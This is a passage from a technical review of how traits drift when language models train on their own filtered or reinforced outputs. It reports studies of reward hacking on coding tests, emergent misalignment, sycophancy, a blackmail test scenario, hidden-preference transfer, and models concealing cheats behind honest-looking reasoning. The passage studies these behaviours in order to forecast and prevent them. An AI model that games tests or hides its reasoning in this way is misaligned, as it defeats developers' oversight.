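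An earlier result is consistent with this prediction but does not test it. *A Science of Scheming*, an overview of Apollo Research's work, includes a July 2026 study finding that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. Production training is usually varied, but it also differs from small experiments in many other ways. A direct test would hold the amount of training constant and change only the number of environments.

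### From GRPO to plain filtering

All of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so their results apply only partly to filtering. With a pass/fail reward, GRPO, like a filter, gives all correct answers to a prompt the same weight and all wrong answers a lower one. Both methods therefore favour the same traits on any single prompt in the first update, but they differ in how much influence they give each prompt. Let d be the trait level of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. The covariance between weight and trait is then as follows.

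| Pass rate | Filter (weights 1 and 0) | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 × d | 0.30 × d |
| 50% | 0.25 × d | 0.50 × d |
| 90% | 0.09 × d | 0.30 × d |

Prompts with very low or very high pass rates have more relative influence under GRPO than under the filter, and this can reverse the direction in which a trait drifts. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 10%, and confident tone is 20 points more common among their correct answers than their wrong ones. The other half have a pass rate of 50%, and confident tone is 10 points less common among their correct answers. For one prompt of each kind, the covariances under the filter add up to 0.018 − 0.025 = −0.007, which pushes confident tone down. Under GRPO they add up to 0.060 − 0.050 = +0.010, which pushes it up. A difference of this kind may have contributed to Chaudhry's result that answers hit the length limit less often after rejection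 sampling and more often after GRPO.

How often answers are sampled also matters. GRPO draws new answers for every update, so a trait that has become more common gets a larger share of the next batch. Filtered training uses one batch for the whole round. Suppose a model copies the hint in 30% of its answers, and copied answers are right 75% of the time while the others are right 40% of the time. Copied answers then make up 45% of those that pass the filter. A model that imitates the filtered answers perfectly will copy the hint 45% of the time, however long it trains on them. Near-total copying would take several rounds, which gives a developer more chances to notice it.

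The probability ratios are less useful for a whole round of filtering than for a single GRPO update. If three updates reduced 512 answers to an effective sample of about ten, a round with hundreds of updates would probably leave an even smaller one. A developer could save intermediate versions of the model and add up the changes between them, but for traits such as length or tone, scoring new answers at the end of the round is simpler.

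A trait may also persist after a filter removes every answer that shows it, a failure that these experiments were not designed to detect. The pattern that Soubki and colleagues found might suggest otherwise, but Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. They examined behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with ones from a different teacher model removed these two behaviours, but dropping the prompts did not. Because the answers came from a teacher, the result does not transfer directly to a model trained only on its own outputs. It does suggest that fine-tuning can pass on a trait through answers that a filter has judged free of it.

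## Traits that shift without appearing in the kept outputs

Several experiments have changed a trait in a model by training it on text that showed no sign of the trait, or on text about a different subject. Yet the breeder's equation predicts no change in a trait when its selection differential is zero. This would be the case for flattery if a filter kept answers that were exactly as flattering as the ones it dropped.

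The change can have three causes. The kept text may differ in a trait that nobody scored, and training may link that trait to the scored one. Training may also alter the trait regardless of what the filter selects, which counts as transmission. Finally, the trait may change on prompts outside the training set, which have no kept outputs and therefore no selection differential.

### Subliminal learning

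Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a surprising case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers instructed a language model (the teacher) to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned another copy of the same model (the student) on the remaining numbers, without the instruction. The student also came to prefer owls.

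Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with other traits and models. For each trait they drew 30,000 sequences from the teacher, removed malformed ones and trained the student on 10,000 of the rest. A control student trained on sequences from the same model without any instruction. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%.

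The effect varied widely. Ministral 8B showed almost none. Training on chess moves transferred preferences less strongly than training on numbers did. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on sequences from teachers that preferred those animals.

Scoring the sequences themselves would not have revealed the trait. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

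Instructed teachers behaved differently from their students, so those students did not train in a self-generated loop. The control student came close to doing so, with a filter that checked only the format. It gave a usable answer to the favourite-animal question about 99% of the time, the same as the untrained model, whereas students of animal-loving teachers did so only about half the time. The control result fits the earlier derivation that training on unfiltered samples of a model's own text has no expected first-order effect on any trait.

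### When the teacher is the model itself

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates this theorem.

The calculus used for breeding values also gives a version for language models. Δ is the list of small differences between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. As before, u(y) is how fast output y's log probability rises with each weight, η is the learning rate, and E is an average over the starting model's outputs.

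| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| Teacher's probability of y ≈ starting probability × (1 + Δ · u(y)) | for small Δ |
| Student's average step ≈ η E[(1 + Δ · u(y)) u(y)] | the student trains on the teacher's outputs |
| = η E[(Δ · u(y)) u(y)] | because u(y) averages zero |
| Δ · step ≈ η E[(Δ · u(y))²] | take the inner product with Δ |

A square is never negative, so on average the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer unless the teacher's changes don't affect the probabilities of the training outputs. If the teacher got its Δ from one gradient step on a trait, the student's step pushes that trait in the same direction, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for other traits.

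When a model is its own teacher, Δ is zero and so is the expected push. Filtering restores the push because the filter's weight w(y) replaces 1 + Δ · u(y). A trait can then shift even without a selection differential, that is, even if it is no stronger in the kept answers than in the full set, provided the kept answers have a higher-than-average a(y). This quantity is the gradient counterpart of a breeding value.

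Two common practices make the teacher differ from the student again. One is to restart every round from the base model, as STaR does. The second round's answers then come from a model that has already changed, so a trait that shifted by chance in the first round could pass to the fresh copy through answers that show no sign of it. The other is to sample answers with a special instruction and then train without it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that work on subliminal learning has focused on a single round of distillation (training a student on a teacher's outputs), and suggests studying whether traits persist over several rounds.

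The theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines later steps using a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to match three extra teacher outputs that stood for no digit. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

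On 78% of steps, the student's training gradient pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. A small average bias per step can therefore produce a large change over a whole run.

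However, a shared starting point is not always enough for a trait to transfer. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that transfer weakened once the teacher had moved far from that starting point. They also trained teachers to confuse two kinds of clothing, then trained students only on the teachers' outputs for digits. Two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion because the teachers' training had barely changed their digit outputs.

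### Scoring a hidden preference

A trait that readers cannot see in a text may still be measurable with the model's own probabilities. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) define a text's preference gap as its log probability under a biased instruction minus its average log probability under neutral ones. If an instruction to love owls makes a number sequence e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, the sequence's gap is 2. They prove that a biased teacher's outputs have a positive average gap whenever the instruction changes what the teacher writes.

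With this score, a case that looked like pure transmission turns out to involve an unmeasured trait. A developer running a self-generated loop could calculate that trait's selection differential in the same way as for any other trait.

The gap poorly predicts the effect of a single training step. In tests on Qwen and Llama models, its correlation with the change caused by one step on one text was between 0.05 and 0.27. Liu and colleagues then sorted the texts into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift after 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85. They attribute the higher correlation to many small effects adding up. But averaging also removes the noise in individual texts, which raises a correlation even if nothing accumulates, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

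Blank and colleagues can partly predict which preferences will pass to a student. An instruction to love an animal shifts the model's internal activity in roughly one direction, called a steering vector, and the student learns a similar shift. For 16 animals, they added each vector to the untrained model and recorded how often it then named the animal. This rate correlated at 0.75 with the student's preference after training. Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer.

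Their results also depend on how the student trains. Preferences transferred under low-rank training, which updates only a small number of added weights, but not when all the weights could change. Transfer also failed with plain gradient descent where it succeeded with Adam. The training algorithm also affects correlated responses in the derivation of the G matrix, because it sets the metric.

### Answers filtered to contain no cheating

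In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) removed every instance of an unwanted behaviour from the training answers, but training still made it more common. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, which they counted as cheating. With an instruction encouraging it to pass the tests by any means, the model cheated in 28% of its answers.

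They then sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats. This left 146 answers, which they also inspected by hand. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the original instruction, which encouraged cheating, and another copy on the same answers without that encouragement. On new problems of the same kind, cheating fell in the first copy and rose above its starting rate in the second.

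Forecasting from the cheating score would have been less accurate than forecasting no change. None of the kept answers cheated, so the selection differential was negative and cheating should have fallen in both copies.

The kept answers contained reasoning about cheating. Half mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. Suppose that without the instruction the model talks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers and cheats in 60% of those and in no others, for a cheating rate of 6%. If training raises such talk to 30% of answers and lowers cheating among them to 40%, the overall rate doubles to 12%.

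A model that learned perfectly would have copied the honest endings along with the reasoning and never cheated. The increase therefore requires both an unmeasured trait and training that passes on the talk about tests more faithfully than the decision not to cheat. Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the final programs alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. When they trained other models on the same 146 answers, cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often from the start. In every model, cheating ended higher without the instruction than with it, so the effect does not depend entirely on a shared starting point.

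Only the copy that kept the instruction went through a true self-generated round, and its behavior matched the prediction from the selection differential. The other copy learned from answers it would have been less likely to write under its training prompt. To forecast drift, a developer should therefore compare the kept answers with new samples drawn under the training prompt, not with the rejected answers.

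### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The insecure code came from outside the models, so they were not training on their own outputs. The training text plainly showed the bad behaviour on programming prompts, but not the change in behaviour on other prompts.

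A control run is essential here too. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on insecure code and measured how often attack prompts drew unsafe answers. The rate rose from 40.75% to 45.40%, but training on secure code instead raised it to 47.85%, so the code's insecurity cannot explain the increase in that model.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between the training subject and others. They trained five models on examples of unsafe or sycophantic advice in one subject, with many different settings, and tested them in several. The rates followed

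Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Here β is the slope of the line, not a selection gradient. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, raising unsafe answers about medicine from 50% to 84% would raise those about home repairs from 31% to 50%.

For each of the 14 pairs of subjects plotted together, one line accounted for at least 90% of the variation across models and settings. Predictions for a model left out of the fit had a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of only 0.16 from sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

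The line is like a genetic correlation between two environments, as in Falconer's mice on good and poor diets. It relates one response to another, so a developer can use it only after training the model. Sycophancy spread almost one for one, so a model that becomes sycophantic about law will probably be about as sycophantic about finance. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on supplied answers, and the slopes may differ for models trained on their own answers.

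### Does learning to cheat spread in reinforcement learning?

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks used in production training, and then behaved badly in unrelated tests. The models trained on their own attempts, so this is much closer to a self-generated loop. However, cheating earned the reward, and the models had first learned about the cheats from prompts or planted documents.

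Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. Cheating appeared consistently in most settings, but broad misalignment did not. The table shows some of the runs in which models learned to cheat. The average covers six misalignment tests, of which Frame Colleague gave by far the highest rates.

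| Model | Source of knowledge about cheats | Average misalignment | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Planted documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Planted documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Planted documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Planted documents | 5.7% | 15% |

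The runs without planted documents better show what reinforcement learning does alone, and their average misalignment was low. In two of the four models, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so that part of the change came from outside text rather than from selection among the model's own answers. The 7B model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in a control run where cheating was impossible, which makes its 12.8% harder to interpret.

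Golechha and colleagues noticed that models penalized for moving away from the original model still cheated, but often wrote reasoning about an honest solution. Without the penalty, the models openly discussed the cheat in their reasoning, and misalignment was higher. As in the experiment with honest answers, the reasoning may affect what spreads more than the final program does.

### Beneficial traits spread too

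Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, looked for the opposite effect in OpenAI's models. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. They then compared the resulting model with one trained using the same amount of computing. The resulting model scored higher on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was significant on three.

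In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For instance, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the reward, a further run used the same conversations as the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved results on seven. The gains therefore depended on which answers the reward favoured, not just on exposure to the conversations.

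The models trained on their own answers, as in a self-generated loop, but with reinforcement learning instead of a plain filter. The missing term is again the change on prompts outside the training set. A breeder would say that honesty about health and honesty about code have a positive genetic correlation, meaning that selecting for one tends to increase the other. However, training on the health conversations rewarded broad qualities, so the result is weaker evidence about a filter that checks only whether an answer is correct.

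### Persona vectors as predictors

If a filter shifts something that text scores miss, measuring the model's internal activity may detect it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that they recorded a model's internal activity while prompts told it to show a trait, such as malice, and again while prompts told it to suppress the trait. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction for the trait. A text's projection measures how far the model's activity on that text lies along that direction.

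The projection onto a persona vector can be treated as another trait score when analyzing a filter. Its selection differential can be positive even when a judge finds the kept answers no more malicious than the rest. Unlike with the internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked, the developer chooses the trait first and then finds the direction.

According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Chen's team showed that persona vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will make a model show a trait. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that data that shifted a model further along an "evil" direction led to more evil behaviour after fine-tuning. But it measured that shift by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, so this result explains a change rather than predicting it.

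Wang and colleagues used a related method to forecast the effects of training without training the model. Their training texts carried hidden preferences, as in subliminal learning. They averaged the internal activity that these texts produce, added a multiple of this average to the untrained model's activity, and asked the model for its favourite animal, leader or place. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target.

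| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Keyword searches of the texts and GPT-4o's judgments of them both predicted no preference. The internal forecast was close for two targets, but it predicted only a seventh of the rise for Reagan and had the wrong sign for New York. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, so the internal forecasts were not quite made in advance.

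The prediction for New York failed partly because of transmission, the change that training causes without selection. Training on ordinary text without the hidden preference reduced mentions of the city to 0.8%. Compared with that control, training on the biased text raised mentions by 2.6 percentage points, which is the direction the method predicted. Forecasts based on internal activity therefore need the same correction for transmission as forecasts based on trait scores.

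Persona directions may also stop working when the training method changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, with only one run per condition, in which pushing a model away from the misaligned direction during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. In the same work, the model's internal drift lined up with the persona direction under low-rank training but pointed slightly the other way under full fine-tuning.

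An internal direction can cause a behaviour even if training produces that behaviour in another way. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced misalignment in up to 62% of answers by amplifying a single internal feature. This shows that such features can control behaviour, but not that training on outputs that pass a given filter will change them. Mukherjee and colleagues found that adding an unsafe direction had the most effect in a model's middle layers, whereas training spread unsafe behaviour most readily when it updated the earliest layers.

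All of these methods require a developer to name the trait in advance. Egan and colleagues propose a way to find an unknown trait. They fine-tune copies of a model on different datasets from the same teacher and look for a weight change that is nearly identical in every copy. Their formula multiplies the average weight change by the inverse of its covariance matrix across datasets, which has the same form as β = P⁻¹s. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered hidden animal preferences that had not been named in advance.

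A developer could apply this to a self-generated loop by training copies on kept answers to different kinds of prompts. But the method always returns some direction, and the developer must exaggerate it and read the model's answers to learn what it does. The method also assumes that useful skills vary more between datasets than the hidden trait does. A filter that always rewards correctness may push every copy in the same intended direction, which could hide the unintended one.

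## Forecasts of drift from first-round measurements

Forecasting a whole run requires an assumption about how the quantities measured at the start will behave later. Soubki and colleagues call this kind of assumption a closure. In two 2026 projects, researchers chose a closure and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened. The first project trained models on answers picked by a judge, so it tests filtering directly. The second covered reinforcement learning runs for Beam, Reflection AI's large model.

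### A loop with a judge as the filter

In the first project, a researcher fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, so that some versions preferred risky gambles and others tended towards insecure code. Each version then went through a few rounds of filtered training. In each round, it wrote six answers to every prompt, and a judge compared each answer with an alternative. The two answers that did best in these comparisons went into the training set. Before the next round, the researcher measured the version's disposition again on held-out prompts.

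For the gambler models, the trait level was the share of answers in which they chose the risky option. For the insecure-coder models, it came from three fixed questions about their own coding habits, and a frozen copy of the base model rated the answers from 0 to 1. The second measure covers only how a model describes its code, and that description could change while the code stayed the same.

The runs differed in their judge and in the sources of the candidate answers and the alternatives. In 32 runs, the model itself generated all the candidates, as in a strictly self-generated loop.

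The researcher measured spread and agreement within each set of six answers and averaged each over the prompts. Spread is the standard deviation of the trait scores, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. They are the σ and r in the breeders' formula for the selection differential, S = i × r × σ. The project estimated S as r × σ, leaving out the selection intensity i, which makes little difference because i is close to 1 when a judge keeps two answers out of six.

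Across 367 rounds, r × σ reproduced the selection differentials with an R² of 0.80. The researcher calculated the agreement, r, from the judge's preferences among the same answers, so this result supports the formula but is not a forecast.

### One round ahead

The project's rule for a single round is that the model's next trait level will equal the mean trait level of the kept answers. In breeding terms, this means a realised heritability of one. The rule has no constants to fit, and a developer can apply it as soon as the judge has chosen which answers to keep, before any training.

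Across 340 rounds, the rule's predictions of the next trait level were off by 0.081 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.128, so the rule removed a little over a third of the error. Some of the remaining error was measurement error, because each trait level came from a limited number of sampled answers. The result is good evidence that trait levels move towards those of the kept answers, but weaker evidence that the realised heritability is exactly one, since a value of 0.9 might have produced similar errors.

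### From the first round to the last

The longer forecast used only measurements from the first round: spread, agreement and the make-up of the candidate pool (how many answers came from the model and how many from elsewhere). The researcher kept these numbers fixed and applied the one-round rule repeatedly. Suppose a model starts with a trait level of 0.40, a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.5, and writes all the candidates itself. The expected shift is 0.15 per round, so the forecast trait level is 0.55 after one round and 0.70 after two.

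These forecasts missed the final trait level by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The errors grew slowly with distance.

| | One round ahead | Four rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from first-round measurements | 0.100 | 0.130 |
| Assuming no change | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The bottom row shows that the models were an average of 0.31 from their starting points after one round and only a little further away after four. Most rounds in the one-round test probably came from later in a run, when the models moved less, which would explain why assuming no change did so much better in that test.

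Predicting no change is an easy baseline to beat when a run begins with a large jump. Guessing the average final value for every run would be a harder one. The observed final values had a standard deviation of 0.370, so this guess would be off by at most 0.37 on average, and by about 0.30 if the values were normally distributed. The forecast's error of 0.118 is still much smaller. Another useful comparison would be a rule that predicts every run will finish at whichever end of the scale its judge prefers, because beating it would require getting the size of the change right as well as its direction.

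The researcher attributes most of the remaining error to changes in agreement during a run, which a forecast with fixed agreement cannot anticipate.

### Ranges instead of single values

A developer cannot tell from a single forecast value how far a run may stray from it. The researcher therefore added random variation at three points: in measuring the trait level from a sample of answers; in the judge's choices, which fall around r × σ; and in training, which lands near the kept mean. The researcher based the size of each variation on the errors observed in the real runs.

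| | Simulated runs | Real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total round-to-round change | 0.709 | 0.648 |
| Changes of direction per run | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| Standard deviation of final values | 0.387 | 0.370 |

The simulations also gave a range for each run that should contain its final value 80% of the time. The ranges contained 89% of the observed values, so they were somewhat too wide. The simulated runs moved about 9% more than the real ones, which suggests that the added variation was slightly too large. The size of that variation came from the project's own runs, so some of the match in the table is built in. Testing on new models or judges would be stricter.

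### Two interventions

If spread and agreement control the drift, changing either of them should change where a run goes. The researcher tried each once.

In the first case, the trait level had stopped moving because the candidate answers were so alike that no judge could shift it by choosing among them. The researcher added answers from the base model, which made the candidates vary again, and the trait level began to move in the direction the judge favoured.

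The added answers could have moved the trait level even without the judge. Suppose the stuck model always chooses the gamble, and half of the new pool comes from a base model that chooses it 30% of the time. The pool's average falls to 65%. Random selection would preserve that average, and training on the selected answers would make the model more cautious. This is the same effect as immigration in the great tits. Isolating the judge's role would require a control run that selects answers at random from the same mixed pool.

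The second intervention changed agreement in a run whose trait level had climbed almost to the top of the risk scale with the base model as judge. The researcher replaced this judge with a rule that always kept the least risky answers, which set agreement to −1, and the trait level fell.

The size of such a reversal depends on how many cautious answers the model still gives. If a model chooses the gamble in 90% of its answers to every prompt, 53% of its sets of six contain no cautious answer and another 35% contain only one. Even with a perfect filter for caution, 71% of the answers kept would therefore be gambles. A model that imitated them perfectly would drop from 90% to 71% in one round, and later rounds would have more cautious answers to select from.

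### The growth equation for Beam

Reflection AI wanted to know which habits of a fine-tuned model would grow during GRPO training. It found that many were already present before reinforcement learning, but that their frequency could then change dramatically. Its forecast uses two measurements from a few dozen groups of scored answers, taken before the first update:

- π, the prevalence, is the share of answers that show the behaviour.
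- g, the selective advantage, is the average reward of those answers minus that of the others, in standard deviations of reward within a group.

Each possible behaviour has a log-weight, a number that sets how likely the model is to choose it. GRPO raises the log-weight in proportion to how often the behaviour appears and how well it scores:

change in log-weight = κη × π × Ā.

Here Ā is the average group-relative score that GRPO gives to answers with the behaviour, and κη is a single constant for the whole training recipe. In the derivation below, Ā is written as Ā₁, and Ā₀ is the average score for all other answers. L is the log-odds of the behaviour, log(π / (1 − π)).

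| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| πĀ₁ + (1 − π)Ā₀ = 0 | GRPO scores average zero within a group |
| Ā₁ − Ā₀ = g | definition of g |
| Ā₁ = (1 − π)g and Ā₀ = −πg | solving the two equations |
| behaviour's log-weight changes by κηgπ(1 − π) | share π times average score (1 − π)g |
| alternative's log-weight changes by −κηgπ(1 − π) | share 1 − π times average score −πg |
| dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π) | the log-odds are the difference between the two log-weights |

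A behaviour with a positive g grows, one with a negative g shrinks, and one with a g of zero stays where it was.

Suppose that heavily formatted answers receive an average reward of 0.55 and the rest receive 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within groups. Then g is 0.2, and heavy formatting should become more common. A penalty of 0.10 for heavy formatting would change g to about −0.2, and it should become less common. A developer can calculate this from answers already scored, without a training run.

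### How slowly rare behaviours grow

A given change in log-odds moves the share of a rare behaviour less than that of a common one. The share changes by π(1 − π) times the change in log-odds, so

dπ/dt ≈ 2κηg × π²(1 − π)².

The standard replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, where each type grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness, has only one such factor. For two types whose fitness differs by s, the equation is dπ/dt = s × π(1 − π). The table compares the two equations, with the speed at 50% set to 100 in each.

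| Share of answers with the behaviour | Standard replicator equation | Reflection AI's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 19 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 64 | 41 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 36 | 13 |

Under the standard equation, a behaviour's share of answers changes about 5 times more slowly at 5% than at 50%. Under Reflection AI's equation, it changes about 28 times more slowly, so the starting share matters much more. With a constant advantage, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes 4.4 times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts at 5% under Reflection AI's equation, compared with 1.6 times under the standard one. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

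The extra factor arises because policy-gradient methods such as GRPO adjust a behaviour's log-weight only when it appears in a sample, so a behaviour in 5% of answers gets few adjustments. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for games research, contrasts this with an algorithm whose updates are not weighted by how often the model already chooses each action. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives that algorithm and connects it to the natural gradient, the method under which the two definitions of the G matrix agree.

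The earlier single-weight model has the same extra factor. One small training step changes its trait level by η × π(1 − π) × S, so the realised heritability of a step falls from about 0.25η when half the answers show the trait to about 0.05η when only 5% do.

Rare traits may spread faster under repeated filtering with thorough training than a forecast based on GRPO would suggest. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* gives a step-by-step form of the replicator equation, which multiplies each action's share by a factor that depends on its payoff, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. A model that imitates its filtered answers perfectly follows this equation, with the pass rate as the factor. In the running example, 70% of confident answers and 30% of the others pass, so each round multiplies the odds of a confident tone by 7/3. If 5% of the answers had sounded confident at first, and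 the pass rates stayed the same, the share would rise to 11%, 22%, 40% and 61% over four rounds.

### Tests on 318 runs

Reflection AI's main numerical test concerns reward itself rather than a side effect. GRPO scores are in units of σ_R, the standard deviation of reward within a group, so their covariance with reward is σ_R² ÷ σ_R = σ_R. Average reward should therefore rise at the rate

dR/dt = κησ_R.

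This is the breeders' formula when the trait is the filter's score itself, so r is 1. Reward rises quickly while the answers to a prompt still differ in quality, and stops rising when they all receive the same reward.

Reflection AI fitted κη on one completed run and reused it for the others. Across 318 runs, the equation's predicted gains in the components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The pass@k ceiling, which is the result a model would reach if it always gave the best of the k answers it can already produce, had a correlation of 0.46. A straight-line fit would explain 62% of the variation in actual gains using the equation's predictions and 21% using the ceiling (the squares of the correlations).

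A correlation does not show whether the predicted gains were the right size. If κη had been twice its correct value, every predicted gain would have doubled and the correlation would still have been 0.79. An average error, like the one in the judge project, would have revealed the mistake.

The test also provides little support for the squared factor in the behaviour equation. With a pass/fail reward, being correct is itself a behaviour, so both equations should apply to it. For a model that is right 5% of the time, the reward equation predicts progress 2.3 times slower than at 50%, and the behaviour equation predicts 12 times slower. The squared factor alone would make it 28 times slower, but g is larger when correct answers are rare. Only the reward equation has a published correlation across the 318 runs.

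Another forecast does use the form of the behaviour equation. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) estimates how often a base model solves each prompt, then moves the log-odds of success at a speed of c(p) × p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate and c(p) depends on the training method. The resulting forecast of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is rough. It is too optimistic for large k in long runs because it assumes every prompt can improve, including those the model will never solve.

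### Which habits grow

Reflection AI reports that the behaviour equation correctly predicted whether various misbehaviours that the reward did not explicitly target would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The predictions used the same κη and only measurements from before training. Reflection AI used these predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary markdown formatting and templated answers.

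This is the closest published evidence on unselected traits in a large commercial model. But the direction depends only on the sign of g, so a correct prediction of direction doesn't test κη or the effect of prevalence. It mainly confirms that a behaviour's average reward before training predicts well how reinforcement learning will change it. Soubki and colleagues found a similar link between direction and initial correlation for features inside a much smaller model.

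During the development of Beam, Reflection AI made the reasoning in its conversational fine-tuning examples shorter and less formulaic. The resulting model began reinforcement learning with the same conversational quality score as before, but improved much faster under the same recipe. The starting level of a trait does not determine how fast it changes. The reward equation could explain the difference if the new model's answers varied more in reward, or if the rewriting changed κη.

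In the other, Reflection AI trained the model on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated user for missing information. It then noticed the model asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Measuring g for such questions in ordinary conversations would have missed the advantage they had in the tasks that required asking. Reflection AI added two graders that penalised this and similar habits, and the questions became less frequent.

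The equation also implies that a behaviour with no examples cannot grow. Before reinforcement learning, Beam rarely abstained when it could not answer a question. Reflection AI therefore fine-tuned it on a set in which about two thirds of the examples were abstentions, taken from the outputs of an earlier version. For the reinforcement learning that followed, the company discarded questions on which every sampled answer earned the same reward, since σ_R is zero for these.

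### Forecasting whether a rare behaviour takes off

A smooth growth curve poorly describes a behaviour that appears only a few times in a run, because the outcome depends on whether those few attempts succeed. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small models trained from scratch on a puzzle game. When the right action was rare, each run either learned to use it everywhere or never learned it.

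The expected number of groups of attempts in which the rare action wins, calculated before training, predicted which runs would succeed. An expected count of about 35 gave a run even odds. For example, if an action wins in one group out of 500, a run would need about 17,500 groups to have a 50% chance of learning it.

The count worked for groups of 4 to 256 attempts and for models with 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. The threshold changed with the learning rate, the model size and the variant of GRPO, so a developer would have to remeasure it for each new training recipe. For rare behaviours, this kind of forecast is more useful than a predicted average, because if half of the runs end at 0% and half at 100%, no run ends near the average of 50%.

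### What each forecast needed

The forecasts differ in what they take from earlier runs and in how hard their tests were.

| | Judge as filter | Reflection AI, reward | Reflection AI, other behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
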